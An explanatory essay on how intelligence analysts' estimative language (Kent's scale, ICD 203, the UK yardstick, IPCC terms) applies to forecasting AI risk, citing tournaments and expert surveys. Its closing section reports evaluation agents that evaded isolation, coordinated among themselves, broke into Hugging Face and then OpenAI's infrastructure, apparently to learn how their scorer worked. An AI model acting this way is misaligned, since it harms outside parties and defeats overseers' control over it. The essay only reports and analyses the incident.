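# Intelligence Estimative Language in the Debate over Stating AI Risk in Words or Numbers

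## What Sherman Kent and ICD 203 prescribe

Estimative language is the wording intelligence analysts use to convey how likely something is when they cannot know it for a fact, such as whether a foreign army will attack or whether a new airfield is military. Analysts in the United States have argued over this wording since the 1950s. Some accept the loose words of ordinary speech, while others want a short list of words, each with a published range of percentages, or the percentages themselves. People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence or warn of its dangers now have the same argument, since they too must judge events that have no track record. Many of them quote a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, informally called p(doom). Others distrust any such figure and write that AI "could" be catastrophic.

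Much of this debate draws on two American documents. The first is Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay in the CIA's in-house journal. The second is *Analytic Standards*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It is better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203.

### "Serious possibility"

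In March 1951 the agencies issued National Intelligence Estimate 29-51, their joint judgment on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, the CIA panel that had overseen the draft. A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the Board had had in mind. Kent answered that they were about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

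Kent then asked the other Board members the same question. Their answers ranged from about 20 percent to 80 percent. This shook Kent more than the chairman's misreading had, because the members had worked on the text together. They had agreed on a phrase but had different judgments in mind, and this was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, set out to build a vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but saw that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. They then started from the numbers and kept five steps between impossibility and certainty.

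| Kent's phrase | Central value | Give or take about | Range that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5% | 2–12% |

Kent's scale has no term for chances between 12 and 20 percent or between 60 and 63. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), noted such gaps and pointed out that Kent had no systematic research on how analysts or their readers understood the words. Kent's usage was also inconsistent. A note to readers under the chart defines "unlikely" as about a 25 percent chance, though the chart puts its synonym "probably not" at 30. In a footnote, Kent admitted that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant,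 yet an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will sound far more dismissive than intended. This problem matters a good deal for catastrophic risks.

Kent reserved "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot estimate at all. He forbade any modifier, which ruled out "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility." The bare word would alert readers to plan for a contingency if analysts used it sparingly, but overuse would make them less responsive to it.

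### Poets and mathematicians

Kent called the colleagues who resisted the scheme "poets" and its supporters "mathematicians". The poets doubted that a writer on human affairs could convey more than a general sense. They liked "may well" and "distinctly possible" because these phrases suggest odds when nobody has the evidence to write "probably". Kent considered this fudging. One poet retorted that Kent was no mathematician himself, but a sociologist giving language "a bogus precision". The poets' better argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss the precision of a carefully chosen "probable". Kent granted the point but said he deplored it and was "not reconciled" to it.

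In 1964, the analysts Kent called "mathematicians" still wrote their estimates in words. Kent wanted them to think in odds and then pick a phrase from one of the five categories, so he was closer to today's advocates of defined words than to those who want percentages alone.

The agencies did not adopt the scale, for several reasons besides opposition. Some important people never learned about it, others laughed at it, and Foster left early. Kent also came to think it impractical to print a glossary inside the back cover of every estimate. Using only five phrases would have cramped the prose, and people kept adding synonyms (the CIA's director, General Walter Bedell Smith, introduced "we believe"). No drafter could tell a director that his handwritten revision was not permissible. So Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and tried to persuade colleagues one at a time.

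One agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), did adopt the scale. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, a history of these efforts, recounts that the DIA printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates under General Daniel Graham, who had worked for Kent. In January 1976 the DIA also ran a trial that used percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters from A to C for confidence in the sources. Of 750 readers surveyed, 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages and few liked the letters, but with so few replies, the result may mainly reflect the views of keen readers. The agency dropped the letters and kept the percentages until at least August 1977. Marchio says the practice ended chiefly because the officials who had pushed for it left. Analysts had also warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than a hunch justified.

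### The table in ICD 203

The failure over Iraq's weapons revived the matter. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, and in 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly express uncertainty. The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state and explain their confidence. Official estimates of those years also carried a text box that ranked likelihood words from "remote" to "almost certainly" but gave no figures. The figures arrived with the version that Director of National Intelligence James Clapper signed on January 2, 2015. Analysts expressing likelihood "must use one of the following sets of terms":

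| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and analysts who mix them must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. While the revision was still a draft, Marchio called it an adaptation of Kent's table and expected it to let analysts give numbers if they chose.

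The ICD 203 table is a loose adaptation of Kent's chart. It closes the gaps between his ranges, but neighboring ranges now share an endpoint, so exactly 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". It also omits "possible". A 90 percent judgment is "almost certain" on Kent's chart but only "very likely" under ICD 203, which also places "highly probable", Kent's synonym for "almost certain", one step below it. A writer who uses "almost certain" and cites both sources therefore has not defined it. The table has no word for probabilities under 1 percent, which is where some people put the chance of an AI catastrophe. When Ho and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet tested whether readers understood the ICD 203 ranges as intended.

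Later amendments have dealt with training and with the ombuds who hears complaints about analysis, and the official text still contains the 2015 table. As of July 2026, ODNI listed ICD 203 among its current directives, under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction". The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, records 2025 amendments to two personnel directives and none to ICD 203. But the list omits the earlier amendments to ICD 203, so it is only weak evidence that the directive hasn't changed.

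### Likelihood and confidence

The directive uses "likelihood" for the chance that an event will happen and "confidence" for the strength of the analyst's basis for the judgment, which includes the logic, the amount and quality of the source material, and the analyst's understanding of the subject. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 percent likelihood, as with a coin known to be fair, or low confidence in a 90 percent likelihood based on a single unreliable informant. Products that give a confidence level must therefore not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty and, where appropriate, which developments would change it.

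In the invented sentence "We have moderate confidence that AI agents are likely to cause a major blackout by 2030," a reader cannot tell how much of the hedging concerns the blackout and how much concerns the evidence. A version that complies would read: "AI agents acting without human direction are likely (55–80%) to cut power to at least a million people before the end of 2030. Our confidence in this judgment is moderate, because it rests on laboratory tests and few real incidents. A successful intrusion into a working grid would raise our estimate." This version also replaces "major" with a minimum number of people losing power, which an observer could check.

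The hunt for Osama bin Laden provides an example of likelihood being confused with confidence. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) describes a March 2011 meeting at which President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad. The CIA team leader was as high as 95 percent, the agency's Michael Morell said 60, most people were near 80, and a few were as low as 30 or 40. The account quoted in the paper describes those near 80 as giving a "confidence level", although the figure was a likelihood. By all accounts, the president struggled to interpret the range of estimates.

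### Scoring a degree of belief

Kent's 65 percent was a degree of belief, not a frequency like the share of rainy days in April, because the invasion of Yugoslavia in 1951 was a single event that would either happen or not. A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, and it can be measured by asking at what odds they would accept a bet on either side. In *War and Chance*, Friedman asks how such subjective judgments can be useful. Part of the answer is that a large number of them can be checked against events. A forecaster has good calibration if, for example, about 80 percent of the things they put at 80 percent happen. Many professionals fall short of this. Friedman collected more than 60,000 assessments from nearly 1,900 national security officials, most of them at military colleges in NATO and partner countries, and ScienceBlog reports that the overconfidence was "overwhelming"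 across ranks and nationalities.

Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster can achieve it by always quoting the average rate. Scoring rules also reward telling likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better on both. Yugoslavia was not invaded in 1951, so the Board members' readings of "serious possibility" would have scored as follows.

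| Reading | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest member, 20% | 0.20² = 0.04 | −ln 0.80 = 0.22 |
| Kent, 65% | 0.65² = 0.42 | −ln 0.35 = 1.05 |
| Highest member, 80% | 0.80² = 0.64 | −ln 0.20 = 1.61 |

One event proves little about anybody's judgment, because an event forecast at 65 percent should fail to happen about a third of the time. But the phrase they all signed can't be scored. If they had written ICD 203's "likely", the Brier score would have been between 0.30 and 0.64.

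Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 65 percent likely expects a Brier score of about 0.23 for saying so and 0.35 for claiming certainty, where lower is better. The rules differ most over rare events. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.1 percent get almost the same Brier score (0.98 and nearly 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9.

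### How the tradition reached AI

Intelligence forecasting influenced the AI risk debate mainly through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agencies' research-funding arm. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a forecasting tournament in which teams put numerical probabilities on questions about world events and were graded with Brier scores. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and called its most accurate participants "superforecasters". Tetlock later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, which now asks superforecasters and experts for probabilities about AI. AI forecasters took numerical probabilities and scoring from this work, with Kent as a founding anecdote.

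Tetlock and Dan Gardner retold Kent's anecdote in *Superforecasting* (2015), and the economist Bryan Caplan repeated it in *Tristan Caplan's Tetlockian Glossary*, where Kent's fellow Board members have become "analysts". Caplan thought standard conventions would not arrive "anytime soon", although ICD 203 had by then required US intelligence agencies to follow one for two years. He also relayed a son's suggestion that every serious book open with a glossary of its probability words.

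In a comment on the post at Econlib (2017), the essayist Gwern Branwen, whom many AI researchers read, objected that the CIA already had a standard set, the "Kesselman List of Estimative Words". This was also a mistake, because the list comes from Rachel Kesselman's 2008 master's thesis on the wording of past estimates, and its ranges are not the official ones. Its "remote" goes up to 15 percent, compared with 5 percent in ICD 203. Gwern labels essays with terms from the list to show how far to trust them. Those labels came up in *The beginning of wisdom is the definition of terms*, an online discussion of AI safety terminology. One participant, who had seen nuance lost in many conversations about doom, argued that shared terms would be worthwhile even if only the AI safety community used them.

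A third route is a chart in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran. Heuer warned in the chapter that words like "possible" and "probable" are a common source of ambiguity. The chart plots how 23 NATO officers translated such words into percentages, with one dot per officer and Kent's ranges shaded behind. The dots for most phrases scatter widely. People who see a copy of the chart online also see Kent's scale, whether or not they know his essay.

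Caplan's post draws on Kent, and Gwern's labels draw on Kesselman. ICD 203 has the most influence inside government, where US agencies must follow it when writing about AI, as they must on any other foreign intelligence subject. Elsewhere, writing about AI risk often only resembles these sources. An AI report that defines "likely" in percentages may have taken the idea from the UK's probability yardstick or the climate panel's scale, and a researcher can post a p(doom) without having heard of Kent.

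## The case for numbers and against vague expert statements

Philip Tetlock's main complaint about words such as "may" and "could" is that the people who use them can never be wrong. His example is a confident forecast that aliens "may" attack the Earth tomorrow, which isn't wrong if no aliens come, because "may" includes "or may not". *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, by Good Judgment Inc, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, adds that pundits who say something could happen take the credit if it does and can reply that they only said "could" if it doesn't. Forecasters who give percentages risk a bad score, and over hundreds of forecasts they build a track record that others can inspect. Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they get this kind of feedback.

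Good Judgment also asks people what vague phrases mean to them. In one workshop it used "fair chance", the phrase the Joint Chiefs of Staff used in 1961 to describe the prospects of the CIA's plan to topple Fidel Castro. Participants' answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the general who wrote the phrase meant about 30 percent, while Tetlock gives the figure as 25. President Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. Good Judgment blames the wording for the Bay of Pigs disaster, as the general himself later did. The story is good evidence that Kennedy misread the phrase, but nobody knows whether "30 percent" would have stopped the invasion.

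Vague words also hide disagreement, as Kent found with "serious possibility", and they hide changes of mind. In early 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", a phrase that Good Judgment's respondents placed anywhere between 21 and 84 percent. The phrase would have fitted all three of these probabilities of an invasion on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts: 34 percent in mid-December 2021, 45 percent on the day Biden spoke and 70 percent two weeks later.

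### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested the usual objection that world politics is too complicated for such precision, and that an analyst who writes "63 percent" is only presenting a guess as a precise number. They used 888,328 forecasts from IARPA's tournament, in which 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers had all answered in percentages, so the researchers made those percentages coarser and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

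The researchers did this by dividing the scale into bins and moving every forecast to the middle of its bin. Two bins represent phrases like "we assess" or "we believe", from which a reader learns only that a claim is probably true, so 95 percent and 60 percent both become 75. With three bins, for low, moderate and high confidence, anything above 67 percent becomes 83. The researchers also tried the seven ranges of ICD 203 and, separately, seven equal-width bins. The table shows the average increase in error for each group.

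| Forecasters | ICD 203 ranges | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses from rounding are huge partly because their errors were small to begin with. If an event happens, a forecast of 95 percent has a Brier score of 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 75 percent raises the score to 0.0625, which is 25 times as high, though 75 percent is still a decent forecast. The superforecasters' median loss, which a few extreme questions can't distort, is 142 percent with two bins and 1.7 percent with the ICD 203 ranges.

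These results count strongly against "we believe" and much less against ICD 203. For forecasters as a whole, using the official ranges reduces accuracy by about as much as a rise in the Brier score from 0.153 to 0.154. The true loss is probably larger, because the method assumes that readers know the table and take the middle of each range.

Precision mattered most at the ends of the scale. Rounding to seven equal bins made superforecasters' forecasts below 14 percent 86 percent less accurate on average, compared with 2 percent for those near even odds. For forecasters in general, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score, presumably because many had been overconfident. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe lie at the low end of the scale, where a number is only worth having from a skilled forecaster. The study's finest scale was whole percentages, so it can't show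 whether anyone can tell a 0.4 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one.

Practice, teamwork and a single hour of training in probability predicted who gained from precision, while education, numeracy and thinking style hardly did. This undercuts the idea that Kent's "poets" are unsuited to numbers. The main limitation for AI is the time horizon, because the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions from their data about forecasts that run for years.

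### "Negligible" and "nearer and nearer"

People who refuse to put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe usually still make claims about it, such as "no chance" or "negligible". A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, has answered such claims with Heuer's chart, which also shows Kent's ranges. "Negligible" could mean one in a million to one person and 1 percent to another. The second figure is ten thousand times the first, and a government might reasonably spend a great deal on the larger risk and nothing on the smaller.

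Numbers also let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day, and says that after such an attack they would put the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand. Those two estimates imply that the risk today is at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, so it cannot also be one in a million. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" now and says it would be "worrying" after the attack has no way to notice such an inconsistency.

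In October 2026 the Free Press Journal quoted Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Readers can tell that his forecast has moved closer, but not from what date or by how much. Hassabis also reportedly expects AGI within two to three years, which is far more useful, though without a probability nobody can say how much a miss should count against the forecast. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg, another co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. The 65 percent estimate will have a Brier score of 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

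Some AI forecasts can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, and calls the estimate "woefully off". Todd had long argued that AGI might come soon and so had some stake in finding that others underestimated progress. But readers can check the numbers for themselves,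 which they could not have done if the forecasts had only said "unlikely any time soon".

Good numbers are also becoming cheap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how much worse these systems do on less traditional questions, including conditional ones such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Much of the AI risk debate consists of questions like these.

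### Probabilities of catastrophe

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was the largest early attempt to collect numerical estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, about 30 of them in AI, forecast a range of disasters, argued in teams and revised their answers. Hadshar and FRI report that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. "Extinction" here included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

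Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which grades participants on how well they predict other people's forecasts. The participants who did this best also gave lower risks. The median extinction forecast among the top fifth of AI experts was 0.24 percent, but that group had only five people. Superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think hard, but it is a poor substitute for finding out who was right, and Tetlock's argument about accountability is much weaker for forecasts this far ahead.

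The numbers made the disagreement plain, and FRI then tried to explain it. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, on which the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

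Arguing seems to have changed people's minds very little. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics would worry more if such a group found these abilities, and the concerned would worry less if it didn't. Yet learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

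The exercise was more successful at locating the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics put the probability at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. But over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of some severe outcome, from extinction to very low human well-being, at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which would not have been clear from a debate over whether the risk was "serious" or "negligible".

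One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary suggested that skeptics only need to point to history, while anyone predicting a break with history has to argue for it step by step. Another agreed but replied that a long argument is probably bad if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The superforecasters turned out to underestimate how fast AI would improve, which weakens that reply, although this is a different mistake from underestimating how likely AI is to kill people.

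FRI's current figures come from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose ninth wave ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the general public said 35 percent. The superforecasters had been less worried than the experts about extinction, but they were slightly more worried about this smaller disaster. Under ICD 203, the experts and superforecasters would both have written "likely".

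LEAP asked for separate forecasts, under slow and rapid AI progress, of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

| Median forecast | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
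| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way separates two disagreements that a single p(doom) combines, one about how fast AI will improve and one about how dangerous it would then be. Two people who both say 5 percent may disagree completely about each. Splitting the question doesn't answer the objection that such figures have no sound basis, but one result from the XPT doesn't depend on them much. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share.

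### A number needs a defined event

A percentage is only as clear as the event it refers to. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments continued as they were. LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 1 percent chance, even with rapid progress. A reader comparing these figures might conclude that the two panels disagree widely about the danger.

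The LEAP and MIT respondents were mostly answering different questions. LEAP defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 800 million people. In the MIT study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. LEAP uses the same $100 billion threshold for its much milder "major harm event". Its experts gave that event a 62 percent chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031, which is not far from MIT's figures.

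Some of the gap remains. MIT's 10 percent applies to each risk separately. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more, but they overlap heavily, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings. The methods also differed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the MIT results, surveyed 272 experts in a three-round Delphi study, a format in which people usually see the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts split 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and MIT FutureTech published the averages. A few very worried people can pull up an average, but they barely affect the medians that LEAP reports.

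Forecasts of AGI suffer even more from loose definitions. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The report grades its own predictions every year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. Grading this one next year will require choosing a definition. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10 percent of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Its median date on that definition is 2050.

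Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a different test. It asks for the date when someone publicly announces a single system that passes all four parts of the test. According to a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, the first part is a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio in which judges ask hard questions and try to tell the system from a human. Longterm Wiki lists the others as robotic abilities and high scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and APPS, a test of programming.

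In the latest figures, from the second half of 2026, Metaculus users' median date for AGI was November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. A separate question with an easier test, for "weakly general" AI, stood at September 2027. The median for AGI had been April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025. Because the question's criteria are fixed, these shifts reflect changes in people's views about AI or in who is forecasting, and not changes in the meaning of AGI.

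Metaculus's AGI questions cite neither Kent nor ICD 203. Users enter dates and percentages, so the question writers have no likelihood words to define and focus on defining the event. But the event that is easiest to check may not be the one people care about. A system could meet all four Metaculus criteria and still be unable to do an office worker's job unsupervised. A system that did most of the world's office work would also not count until it passed the robotics test.

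## The case for words with published ranges

In 2024, an AI safety researcher proposed that colleagues adopt the likelihood terms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, especially in position papers and writing for the public. The proposal began the online discussion of AI safety terminology in which Gwern's labels came up. The IPCC has published ranges for its terms since the 1990s, and the proposal listed ten of these terms. "About as likely as not" covers 33 to 66 percent, and each of the other nine has a range that starts at 0 or ends at 100 percent.

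| Term for likely events | Probability | Term for unlikely events | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more | Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |
| Extremely likely | 95% or more | Extremely unlikely | 5% or less |
| Very likely | 90% or more | Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Likely | 66% or more | Unlikely | 33% or less |
| More likely than not | Above 50% | None | |

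Climate scientists have had to explain probabilities to people who rarely think in them, during a political fight. The author thought AI safety now faced the same mixture of scientific disagreement, bad faith and honest confusion. Defined words won't help with bad faith, and experts who disagree can use numbers. But the author suspected that most people who dispute the risks misunderstand what researchers are claiming, and hear "AI will definitely kill everyone" when a researcher has said something much weaker. A shared vocabulary might help them. The IPCC's was the obvious choice because the panel had used it through thirty years of controversy and refined the terms that proved unclear.

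The author thought that giving numbers was usually better, and wanted standard terms only where a writer would have used words anyway. The idea was very close to Kent's, but it reached AI safety through climate science. The author hadn't heard of the intelligence agencies' lists, or of the phrase "words of estimative probability", until commenters brought them up.

### Overlapping and separate ranges

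The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an event with a 97 percent chance is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. ICD 203 and the UK's probability yardstick give each term a separate range. The 2024 author preferred overlapping ranges because researchers more often want to claim "at least 66 percent" than "between 56 and 70 percent". Researchers who want a range that narrow can state it in numbers.

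That works for a scientist reporting a strong finding, but less well for risks. The IPCC's range for "unlikely" starts at zero, so a writer can use the word for both a 30 percent chance of disaster and a one-in-a-million chance. An analyst who writes "unlikely" under ICD 203 commits to a chance of at least 20 percent. Overlapping ranges also make forecasts harder to score. If a "likely" event doesn't happen, the Brier score is between 0.44 and 1 on the IPCC scale, compared with 0.30 to 0.56 on the yardstick. The author also described the choice between "likely" and "very likely" as a matter of the writer's "confidence level", which confuses likelihood with confidence, though ICD 203 tells analysts to keep them separate.

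The scales also contradict one another. A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203, a "realistic possibility" on the yardstick and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale. Writers who use defined words therefore have to name their scale every time.

### The yardstick at work

British officials deliberately chose to express likelihood in words. According to the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent could look too precise. The yardstick is also meant to keep analysts from writing "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hints at a judgment without making one. Under the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should explain the meaning of any other likelihood wording they use.

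The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published two assessments of AI and cyberattacks that use the yardstick. The table sets the yardstick's ranges beside judgments from the second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

| Term | Approximate range | A judgment that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective |
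| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI tools will give more states and other groups the means to break in |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar tools |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027, if defenses lag or stay the same |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are developed by 2027 |
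| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | None |
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defense by 2027 |

The yardstick has gaps between its ranges, and no term covers exactly 50 percent, but this probably matters little in practice because the figures are approximate. Some officials turn the words back into numbers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the UK's National Risk Register, describes how assessors use the yardstick to score malicious risks such as cyberattacks. They combine an attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability to get a percentage, which they can plot beside the non-malicious risks.

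The NCSC's assessments are far clearer about likelihood than most writing on AI risk, but they have weaknesses that a table of words can't fix. Five of the six key judgments from May 2025 contain "almost certainly", and some of them could hardly turn out wrong. One is that keeping pace with the most advanced AI will almost certainly be "critical to cyber resilience for the decade to come". The reader knows that "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent, but not what would make the judgment false. The British guidance also provides for ratings of high, moderate or low confidence, but neither published assessment includes any.

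The earlier assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, so a reader could excuse almost any miss by saying that one had happened. The 2025 text does not make this assumption and warns that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a 55 to 75 percent chance.

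### Was "unlikely" wrong?

The NCSC's most testable judgment in May 2025 was that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks was "unlikely to 2027". It looked sound at the end of that year. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which covers evidence from before December 2025, found that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in their operations, but as a tool to assist them.

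Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked. Cotra, quoted in Defense One (2026), called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving. The counts are approximate because the team had six days on OpenAI's premises and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigators also didn't examine the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

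Whether this counts against the NCSC depends on how one reads its sentence. No human directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the operation was certainly advanced. But the NCSC was writing about criminals and hostile states, and these agents started out on a leading AI company's own computers, some of them running on a model the company had not released. The break-in is strong evidence that the capability existed by July 2026, but much weaker evidence that any attacker had it. The NCSC gave no criteria for deciding whether its forecast was right, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

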